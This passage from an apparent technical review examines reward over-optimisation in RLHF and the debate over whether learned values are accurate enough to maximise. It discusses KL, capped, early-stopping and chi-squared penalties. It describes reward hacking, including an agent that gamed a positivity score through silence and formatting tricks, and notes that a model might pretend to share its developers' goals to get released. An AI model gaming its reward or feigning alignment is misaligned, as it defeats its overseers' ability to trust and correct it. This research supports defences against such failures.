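A proxy that would be disastrous to maximise can still be useful under light optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this in Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and chooses a new mixture to maximise

λ × average proxy reward − KL(new mixture‖starting mixture)

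This is the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF, with λ in place of 1/β. According to the theorem, for any information budget K above zero, some proxy carrying at most K bits, combined with some positive λ, gives an expected true reward above V₀. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing between them.

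In the proof, the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus independent normal noise. Making η smaller reduces the information as far as necessary. At λ = 0 the agent keeps the starting mixture and gets V₀. As λ increases from zero, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ gives an expected true reward above V₀.

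Suppose two policies have true values of 0.7 and 0.3, each leads to its own outcome, and the designer has no idea which is better. V₀ is then 0.5. If η is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy carries less than a thousandth of a bit about which policy is better. At λ = 0.5, this small amount of information raises the expected true value slightly, to about 0.502.

The theorem proves that such a proxy exists but does not show that any given judge is one. Nobody can build a judge by adding noise to the true reward, and a real judge's errors may occur mostly on bad outputs. For an arbitrary judge, the same calculation gives an initial rate equal to the average covariance between proxy reward and true value across the starting policies. Light optimisation therefore helps if that covariance is positive and harms if it is negative.

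In the earlier example, where rare exploits have a score of 10 and a true value of −20, the covariance is (1 − f)(1 − 200f), where f is the fraction of outputs that are exploits. With one exploit in 1,000 it is about 0.8, so a little optimisation helps. It falls to zero at one exploit in 200. If exploits are more common than that, even the lightest optimisation lowers true value.

Developers could estimate this covariance by having people rate a sample of the base policy's outputs, though the sample would have to be large enough to include the exploits. The estimate would apply only to values of λ close to zero. If one in 1,000 of the base policy's outputs is an exploit, the covariance is well above zero, yet at λ = 1 (the earlier case of β = 1) most of the optimised policy's outputs are exploits.

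## The dispute over whether learned concepts are accurate enough to maximise

The theorems on maximised objectives do not establish how large a learned judge's errors would be in practice. Writers on AI alignment have argued about this since before deep learning became widespread, mostly in essays and online discussions. They disagree about whether a model that has learned a human concept well, such as "face" or "good outcome", has learned it accurately enough for a powerful system to maximise.

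### The fragility of value

The pessimistic side starts from *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Yudkowsky argues that human values have several components, and that losing just one of them could ruin everything. This is a stronger claim than that human values are complicated, because a complicated goal could still give good results if it were slightly wrong. Marklund and colleagues' information bound is closer to the claim about complexity.

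Yudkowsky gives three examples of such minds. One has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings that come with discovery and love but doesn't care whether the discoveries or the lovers are real. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the first mind to notice a mistake. He thinks the human dislike of repetition is an accident of evolution, and that most maximisers would explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found.

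These examples support a narrower claim than people often take from the essay. Yudkowsky wrote that some single losses would be fatal, not all of them, and each of his examples removes a whole component. *Value fragility and AI takeover*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), uses a broader definition, in which slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* points out that Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim too. For example, Yudkowsky has written that value falls off rapidly once someone starts altering an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness.

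Carlsmith also reconstructs the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this. A slightly wrong goal may correlate with the right one among familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the correlation breaks down. The highest score in that space is then no evidence of true value, so the winning option is worth no more on average than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing.

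This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors reaches the same result in the limit. But their theorem on light-tailed errors reaches the opposite result, with true value rising as selection gets stricter. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because it needs to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

### The comparison with faces

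Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk) questions whether an argument about missing components also applies to small errors. Grace writes that the same reasoning would make faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet models that learn from photographs of faces don't leave out noses. She shows eight unselected images from a website of computer-generated faces and says almost none on the site look abnormal, although she once saw one made of green goo.

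Grace thinks forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. A model that learns from many examples makes smaller errors of different kinds.

A simple calculation supports her distinction. Suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between pleasure P and novelty N, and the true value of the result is √(P × N). The best split is half and half. If the agent instead maximises P^w × N^(1−w), it puts a share w of its effort into pleasure.

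| Weight w on pleasure | True value, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

Leaving out novelty destroys all the value, as in Yudkowsky's example, but a modest error in its weight loses very little of it. But the calculation covers only errors in the weights. A learned judge can have every weight about right on familiar options and still be badly wrong about options unlike any in its training data.

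Grace uses d for the distance between human values and the values an AI system acquires from training on them. She sees two things that could make d large. One is the limited number of training examples, though more data reduces that error. The other is that training might produce a system with quite different goals that pretends to share its developers' goals so that they will release it, in which case d could be almost anything. If developers avoid that second problem, she thinks d could be very small.

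The error in a learned concept of human values may not need to be zero. People's values differ, so "human values" covers a range, and an AI system whose values fell within that range might be no worse than another person. Grace adds that she can't describe a goal that is close enough to human values for training to produce it but would still be disastrous. She concedes that nobody knows how close an AI system's values need to be.

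### Sampling a concept and maximising it

Critics of the comparison objected that an optimiser would search all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest, rather than produce a typical generated face. They expected that image to look nothing like a face. Defenders replied that image generators don't run such a search. The website that Grace used runs a generative adversarial network, in which one network turns random numbers into images while another learns to tell those images from real photographs. The first network learns to make images that the second classifies as real. When someone visits the site, it shows an image made from random numbers. Setting all the random inputs to zero, their most probable value, still produces an ordinary face.

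Sampling from a learned concept and maximising it require different kinds of accuracy. If a generator produces a malformed face once in 10,000 images, someone who looks at 100 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing one. When a system maximises a detector's score, only the highest-scoring image matters, and the generator might produce that image less than once in a billion draws. A website full of convincing faces is therefore good evidence that a model has learned what faces look like, but almost no evidence about the image that a detector would score highest.

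Even a good generator can give bad results when someone searches for its most probable output. A language model's most probable text, for example, tends to be very short or repetitive, although ordinary samples from the same model read well.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the classic study of maximised classifiers, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) repeatedly altered random images and kept the changes that made a classifier more confident. The resulting images included visual static and abstract patterns that people couldn't recognise, but the classifiers identified them as particular digits, animals or objects, often with more than 99% confidence. One of these classifiers misread only about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits.

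Later work showed that this failure depends on how the classifier is trained. In adversarial training, an algorithm looks for the small change to each training image that would most mislead the classifier, and the classifier then learns from the altered image. Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, altered images to raise the class scores given by a classifier trained this way, and got recognisable pictures of the intended objects. But they limited the search by starting each picture from a blurry pattern based on real images of that class and letting it change only within a fixed limit. Their work therefore shows that robust training can make a stronger search safe, but not that the highest-scoring possible image would be a good one.

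How much error a maximised judge can tolerate depends on where its errors fall. If the proxy score is within ε of the true value for every possible option, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, by the same reasoning as in the earlier bound on regret. For example, if the error on a scale from 0 to 10 is never more than 0.5, the chosen option is at most 1 point worse than the best, however hard the system searches.

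Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that small differences of this kind are harmless. They worry about a judge that is nearly perfect in simple situations that people easily understand but much less accurate elsewhere. The judge in the earlier rare-exploit example had an average error of 0.03, but its largest error was 30. When a system samples, an error matters in proportion to how often it comes up, but one large error anywhere within a maximiser's reach can ruin its result.

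Yudkowsky's more recent case, made with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also concerns unfamiliar situations. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases one of the book's core arguments as the claim that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Grace's comparison doesn't answer this argument, because the generated faces resemble the photographs that the model learned from.

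An imperfect proxy can be safe to maximise if the available options are few enough. An agent that maximises its score in the Atari game Breakout becomes very good at the game. The score isn't exactly what human players care about, but the agent has only a few possible moves, and none of them lets it score in a perverse way. A system that acts in the wider world has many more options.

Sampling avoids the search for extreme scores, but critics doubt that it can do enough, because a model that writes typical essays is little help to someone who wants an excellent one. Defenders answer that a generator can be combined with a judge to sample good essays in particular, which is roughly what training with a KL penalty does. The critics reply that this gives up quality to stay typical. They think many good futures would look strange by present standards, so a system that stayed close to what people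 had already done could not reach them.

Labels for values are also less reliable than labels for faces. People who look closely hardly ever mistake something else for a face, but they can easily approve of a bad result, as the people fooled by the robot hand did.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think the comparison is irrelevant, because they expect an advanced AI system to understand human values well and doubt only that it would care about them. The accuracy of a learned judge still matters to developers who use one, because they have to train the judge before they can optimise against it. The result depends on how accurate the judge is at that stage, not on what a more capable system might understand later.

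### Turner's case against optimising a grader

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, denies that safety requires a judge accurate enough to maximise. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he criticises designs in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the first part aims for the highest grade. A capable planner with that aim has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. The grader must then resist being fooled by a planner that may be more capable than it is.

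Turner's alternative depends on the difference between wanting good outcomes and wanting high grades. Someone who wants friends has an imperfect idea of what makes a good friend, which a skilled con artist could exploit. But they don't look for whoever would most strongly trigger that idea, because being fooled wouldn't get them a friend. Similarly, an agent that cared about outcomes would have reason to avoid plans that exploited its own misjudgements. Turner concludes that such an agent's concepts could contain errors without leading to disaster, and that developers should try to build such agents instead of ever more robust graders.

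One reply is that any planner still has to compare plans. Turner accepts that if an agent happened to consider a plan, it would favour the plan more strongly the better it seemed. A plan that exploited the agent's misjudgement would seem excellent. The agent's safety therefore depends on not coming across such plans or on recognising them in time, and both become harder as the search gets wider.

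Grace, like Turner, questions whether useful systems have to be maximisers. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge set of reflexes, without ever looking for new ways to tidy it. She adds that if maximisers tend to cause damage, customers will have a reason to prefer systems that are less like them. Jenner and Treutlein reply that reflexes could work for a task such as driving a car, but that a system that reliably achieves a goal humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find new ways to do so. They expect most of these ways to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They think a safe way to achieve such goals should exist, but that nobody yet knows how to build a system that would follow it.

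Turner's argument is about what an agent is trying to do, but a judge's errors can be exploited even when no agent is trying to exploit them. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, selecting the outputs that the proxy scored highest was enough to find its mistakes. Reinforcement learning likewise strengthens whatever scores well, whatever the model's goals are. If developers use a flawed judge to train an agent's values, those values may be distorted before the agent makes any plans. Turner's proposal would remove one source of pressure on the judge, but developers would still need a reliable way to instil the right values.

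### Whether there is one set of values to miss

According to the broad version of the fragility argument, one set of values is correct and every other set is a potential disaster. Carlsmith objects that this applies to people as well as machines. As he reconstructs the argument, any difference in values can be fatal, however small, and people's values clearly differ. Some of his friends would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or a life of ideal experiences inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky uses as examples of worthless futures. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree slightly about the best kind, and would then ruin the future by one another's standards.

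Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that each person could trust only their present self, since even reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and thinks many people would produce a future far better than a worthless one. A defender could reply that people's values would converge with enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

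If the differences between people's values would be tolerable even under extreme optimisation, then small differences are not always disastrous, and the dispute returns to Grace's question of how close is close enough. Carlsmith suggests that the human case could offer clues about AI systems, but these are limited because no one has optimised the whole world for a single person's values.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in his sequence *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner goes further and denies that people have one exact set of true values. He argues that a person is a physical system, and that working out what that system wants requires choosing a model of it. Even with complete knowledge of someone's brain, several models would fit the facts and attribute different desires to the person. He thinks more than one of them can be acceptable.

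Steiner calls the usual picture "Absolute Goodhart", in which an AI system has to hit a tiny target and any miss is a disaster. He replaces it with "Relative Goodhart", in which we can only compare one inferred set of values with another. The mathematical arguments still apply, but they now show that reasonable accounts of what people want diverge under strong optimisation. On this view, a system behaves badly if it interprets people in ways they would object to, resolves conflicts between interpretations in ways they dislike, or pushes the world into conditions where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. The goal is to land somewhere in what he calls the "fuzzy blob" of values that people could reasonably be said to have.

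This makes the target larger, but a judge's gross errors still fall outside it. Steiner discusses dolphins that are rewarded for each piece of litter they bring and learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces. On any sensible account, the trainers wanted a clean pool. He accepts that the ordinary assumption of true values works well in such easy cases. The exploits in the earlier calculations are also easy cases, because they are bad by any reasonable standard. His criticism matters more for near misses, such as a slightly unusual balance between pleasure and novelty, which are failures under the absolute picture but might not be under his.

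Steiner says his account does not solve the alignment problem. He favours systems that are cautious about moving the world into unfamiliar conditions, where the interpretations of people's values differ most. He acknowledges that this caution could be a serious drawback for anyone with ambitious plans. A reader commenting on the essay objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies.

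## Keeping the optimised policy close to a trusted one

Developers can build some caution about unfamiliar options into training by keeping the optimised policy close to one they already trust. They usually do this with a KL penalty, where a larger β holds the policy closer to the base policy. Several recent papers treat this as a stopgap. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a flawed score can push the policy but does not correct the score. How well the hedge works depends on how large the judge's errors are and on whether the base policy deserves the trust.

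### How the penalty treats an exploit

The best policy under the penalty reweights the base policy's outputs by e^(score/β), so each extra point of score multiplies an output's weight by e^(1/β).

In the rare-exploit example, 0.1% of outputs have a score of 10 and a true value of −20. At β = 1, these exploits have a weight of about 22 and make up 93% of the optimised policy's outputs. At β = 5, their weight drops to 0.0074, compared with 1.02 for all the ordinary outputs together, and they make up 0.7%.

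| Restraint | Share of exploits | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 93% | −18.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 12% | −1.9 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 0.7% | 0.05 |
| KL penalty, β = 1, scores capped at 3 | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| Best-of-20 | 2.0% | 1.4 |

At β = 5 the policy is fairly safe but hardly better than the base policy. Ordinary outputs improve by only 0.2 on average, and the few exploits cancel most of that gain. No other β does much better, since the expected true value peaks at about 0.06, near β = 6.

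Best-of-20 reaches 1.4 at a divergence of about 2 nats from the base policy. Closeness to the base policy doesn't explain this result, because a KL-penalised policy at the same divergence would return exploits 37% of the time. Best-of-n uses only the rank of each score, while the KL-penalised policy also depends on its size. Best-of-20 therefore makes no output more than 20 times as likely, however high the judge scores it. If the exploits scored 20 instead of 10, best-of-20 would return them just as often, but their share under the KL-penalised policy with β = 5 would rise from 0.7% to 5%.

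The formula implies that, roughly, the penalty keeps an exploit rare only while its score is well below β × log(1/f), where f is the exploit's share of the base policy's outputs. At β = 1 and f = 0.001, that limit is 6.9 points. At β = 1, an exploit that occurs once in a million of the base policy's outputs would make up more than half of the optimised policy's outputs if it scored a little above 14.

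### Capping the scores

Capping the scores removes much of this sensitivity to size. If developers treat every score above 3 as a 3, the exploits' weight at β = 1 falls from 22 to 0.02, and the expected true value rises from −18.5 to 0.7. The cap does little harm here, because only about one ordinary output in 740 scores above 3.

The cap still needs to be combined with a penalty. As β approaches zero, the policy samples only from outputs that reach the cap, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities, and 43% of those outputs are exploits. A cap of 2 would reduce that to 4%, because far more ordinary outputs reach it. Developers who don't know which scores come from exploits have to guess where to set the cap.

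Kwa and colleagues point out that reward caps suit some tasks better than others. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a stock-trading agent makes or loses much of its money in a few extreme events. If its developers capped its rewards, a large loss and a ruinous one would be penalised equally, so the cap itself would add error to the proxy.

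### Stopping early

In the gold-model experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping the run early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so Gao and colleagues left it out of their other runs. They warned that the result might be very sensitive to training settings. Their training algorithm also implicitly penalised moving away from a recent version of the policy. This implicit penalty seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit one did, and they didn't know why.

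If the penalty works by stopping optimisation early, developers need to know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from the geometry of policies. It describes each policy by its visit counts, meaning how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. The angle between the true and proxy rewards' directions measures how much the two rewards disagree, and it is zero exactly when they rank every policy in the same order.

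The policy starts inside the solid, and training moves it roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can improve the proxy only by moving along that face, in a new direction that may lower the true reward.

Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is the number of rooms it cleans plus the number of vases it leaves intact, and the proxy counts only rooms. At first the robot can clean more rooms by wasting less time. Once it wastes none, it can clean more only by rushing, and it breaks two vases for each extra room. Each extra room then raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.

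Karwowski and colleagues' rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle. Training should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance moved < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

For the robot, the angle between "rooms" and "rooms plus vases" is 45 degrees, and sin 45° is 0.71. While the robot is only wasting less time, the proxy rises at its maximum rate of 1 per unit of distance. When it starts to rush, it moves one unit in rooms and two in vases, a distance of √5, so the rate drops to 0.45, which is below 0.71, and training stops. If it lost only half a vase per extra room, the rate would be 0.89. Training would rightly continue, because the true reward would still be rising.

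The rule tolerates any error in the proxy that keeps the angle within θ. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to be roughly true of most optimisers, the rule also picks the point on the training path with the best worst-case true reward. They tested it in small simulated environments, with up to 512 states in the randomly generated ones, and many pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would start to fall, even when most of the others would still be rising.

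Developers must also supply θ, which they can estimate if they can measure true reward on some behaviour, for instance by asking experts. If their estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the policy is as bad as one trained without any restraint. Visit counts are also hard to estimate in large environments, and nobody has shown that the rule works for a language model.

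### Heavy-tailed scores

A policy can stay close to the base policy and still get a much higher proxy score. Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an average score as high as you like while its KL divergence from the base policy is as close to zero as you like.

Suppose the trusted policy's chance of a score above x is 1/x² for any x above 1, so that its average score is 2. A new policy raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred, and is otherwise unchanged. Its average score is about 22, and its divergence from the trusted policy is 0.08 nats. Another policy raises the chance of a score above 100,000 from one in ten billion to one in 10,000. It gains the same 20 points with a divergence of 0.0013 nats. If the trusted policy's scores were standard normal, a gain of 20 points would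 require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

The proof generalises this. Raise the chance of a score above t to c/t, for some fixed c. Those outputs score more than t, so the average rises by at least about c, and the divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log( 1 / P(score > t) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty approaches zero as t increases. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models by showing that some policy produces exactly this shift in the distribution of whole texts.

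Theorem 2 shows that if a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, limiting the divergence from that policy limits how much the quantity's average can change, and the change goes to zero as the divergence does. Together, the theorems imply that if true value is light-tailed but the judge's errors make its scores heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy scores with almost no divergence and no more true value than the base policy. These policies behave normally nearly all the time but occasionally produce an output with an extremely high score.

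When scores are unbounded and heavy-tailed, the average of e^(score/β) is infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however large β is. But these theorems prove only that bad policies exist and don't establish that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty the score and the divergence would more probably grow together, which could allow true value to rise. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, where they expect true value to end up near the base policy's.

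Theorem 4 describes errors that the penalty tolerates. If the error X and the true value V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then average true value grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The score is V + X, so the weight e^((V + X)/β) splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the policy reweights true value exactly as it would under a perfect judge, and the error only adds KL divergence. If V and X are both standard normal, average true value is 1/β with or without the error, but the error doubles the KL divergence.

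Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's on the chat model's texts, but Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have had a divergence of 13 nats, for a gain in average score of less than 0.03.

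This makes the catastrophic case less likely for judges like these, but the evidence could miss rare exploits. A sample of 16,000 texts has a 1.6% chance of including an exploit that occurs once in a million texts. The search also covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Light tails are not enough by themselves, since Theorem 4 also requires independence. The rare-exploit judge, whose errors never exceed 30, shows how much damage the penalty allows without independence.

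### A base policy that only imitates

The penalty assumes that staying close to the base policy is safe. Developers may trust the people whose behaviour the base policy learned from, but the base policy only predicts what those people would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty can fail for this reason, especially in new situations.

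Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, and the imitator, which can't be sure of that, gives pressing it a 1% chance. The imitator still predicts the operator very well, with a divergence of 0.01 nats. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of only log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the operator. Training the imitator well therefore makes its own divergence from the operator small, but doesn't limit how far an agent close to the imitator can diverge from the operator.

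Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows how small the penalty for such behaviour can be. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter ones more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is a second one under which the demonstrator behaves identically until some event E, and then follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If E has never happened, both fit the data equally well, so the imitator keeps the second but gives it less weight, by a factor of about 2^−Δ, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to specify E, the reward function and the search for a high-reward policy.

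An agent that waits for E can therefore switch to that policy using about 0.69 × Δ nats of its budget. If Δ were 30 bits, a budget of 21 nats over the agent's whole lifetime would be enough, even if no human demonstrator would ever behave that way. The bound doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that aren't in their enormous datasets.

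An experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the base policy. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. The agent's reward was a separate classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The agent couldn't exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum score. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing so that more replies would fit. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence with moderate success. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once a conversation has fallen silent, Mixtral predicts more silence. Another language model rated the original Mixtral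 teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85%.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to making something about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly answering with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, silent turns were at least as frequent even though the divergence per token was lower, so developers who monitor only the per-token average could miss the problem.

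The experiment is small, with three usable runs at each budget, and the figure for real conversations is a guess. The runs show an agent amplifying a simple behaviour to which an imitator still gave some probability, but they don't establish the stronger claim that behaviour earning near-maximal reward always has a short description. The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues don't attribute the problem to KL divergence itself. Developers could instead limit total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. But then only reward-maximising actions would become more likely, even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

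Their remedy is a more cautious imitator, which Cohen developed with other colleagues in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put the chance of pressing the button at 20%, 1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the set includes the true model, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the trusted person. In theory, the set very likely includes the true model when the settings are suitable.

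This restores the tolerance for error that the penalty seemed to offer, since the judge can be badly wrong without the agent doing things the demonstrator never would. However, the agent must occasionally ask for help, though this becomes rare over time, and there is a limit to how far it can surpass people. Nobody has tested the remedy, because there is no practical way to approximate the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards an approximation, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic.

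### The chi-squared penalty

Other researchers keep the base policy and change the measure of distance. The chi-squared divergence of a policy P from the base policy Q is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)² / Q(y) − 1

KL divergence penalises the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become, while chi-squared penalises the ratio itself. Raising the exploits from 0.1% to 93% of outputs gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 865. In the heavy-tailed example, the two policies that gained 20 points with KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.0013 nats would each have a chi-squared divergence of about 100. As long as the scores have a finite variance, limiting chi-squared also limits the gain in average score, which removes the loophole in Theorem 1.

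Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to guarantee an improvement in true reward. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the base policy. The proxy can be wrong by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never produces, as long as the correlation stays positive.

The reasoning is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². Moving to a new policy can raise the average error by at most the square root of that variance times χ², so

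gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ) / r

If the correlation is perfect, the subtracted term is zero and no penalty is needed. The weaker the correlation, the more a policy must gain on the proxy per unit of chi-squared for the guarantee to be useful.

If the penalty is w × χ² instead of the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor that rises linearly with its score, rather than exponentially, and never drops below zero. In the rare-exploit example with w = 0.5, each exploit becomes about 11 times as likely, compared with 930 times under the KL penalty at β = 1. Exploits then make up 1.1% of outputs, and the expected true value is about 0.6. The correlation in this example is 0.64, and the inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.33 over the base policy. The actual gain is 0.61. The best choice of w gives an expected true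 value of about 0.73. Without a cap, the KL penalty doesn't come close to that value at any β.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares visit counts, which reflect the situations the agent gets into as well as its actions. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF compares only the actions that two policies take in a given situation. For example, a slight turn of the wheel at the edge of a cliff is a small change in a driver's actions but a large change in outcome.

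They tried the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. The traffic simulation, for example, placed a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The proxy reward was average speed and the true reward was short total commute time, which agree under ordinary driving. In all four settings, optimising the proxy without restraint led to a lower true reward than the base policy's, and penalties on visit counts worked better than penalties on actions. Chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to the choice of penalty weight and often gave a higher true reward. Visit counts are hard to compute, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the divergence. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on that estimate.

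*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) makes a similar proposal for methods like DPO, using chi-squared regularisation when training directly on preference data. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this work as primarily theoretical. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds KL regularisation strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but shows that the two differ little when the policy has to stay near the base.

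### Choosing how hard to optimise

All these methods require the developer to set a number, whether β, a cap, θ or the weight on chi-squared. Aouad and colleagues' law relates the KL budget to the number of comparisons, and Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that for some weak proxies a little optimisation pressure is better than none, but neither gives a setting for a particular judge. More recent methods find a setting by measuring true value on a sample.

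*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) covers methods that draw several outputs and select one. These include best-of-n and soft best-of-n, which picks output i with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is random when λ is zero and approaches the top scorer as λ grows. The paper also introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples around a chosen average. If the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the exact KL-penalised solution, without any retraining.

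Scores aren't usually spread evenly, but developers can spread them evenly by replacing each score with its rank among the base policy's outputs. Using ranks also stops the penalty's effect from depending on the size of the scores. In the rare-exploit example, a policy optimised on ranks with a KL penalty of β = 1/20 returns exploits about 2% of the time, the same rate as best-of-20.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses outputs with known proxy and true scores to find the setting at which average true value peaks. The search is easy if there is only one peak, and their Theorem 1 says that average true value either moves in one direction as pressure rises or turns exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which can't be right. Suppose an output is worth 1 if the judge ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Average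 true value under best-of-n is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it turns twice. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if an output's true value turns at most once as the judge's ranking of it rises. The rare-exploit judge meets this condition, but developers would have to check whether a real judge does.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tune the trust placed in the base policy as well as in the judge. Their policy is proportional to

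Q(y)^a × e^(b × score(y))

and they choose a and b to maximise true value on a small set of graded examples. With a = 1 this is the usual KL-penalised solution with b in place of 1/β. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", the name for the general version, which combines any number of models in this way.

They tested the combination of base model and judge on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, using an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set. The base model got 63% right when sampled and 66% when it gave its most probable answer. With weights tuned on 200 questions, the combination was generally more accurate on the other 4,041 than the base model or the judge alone. The judge's weight shrank as its accuracy fell. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing, the tuning set the weight to zero or, where allowed, made it negative, which makes a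 reliably wrong judge useful.

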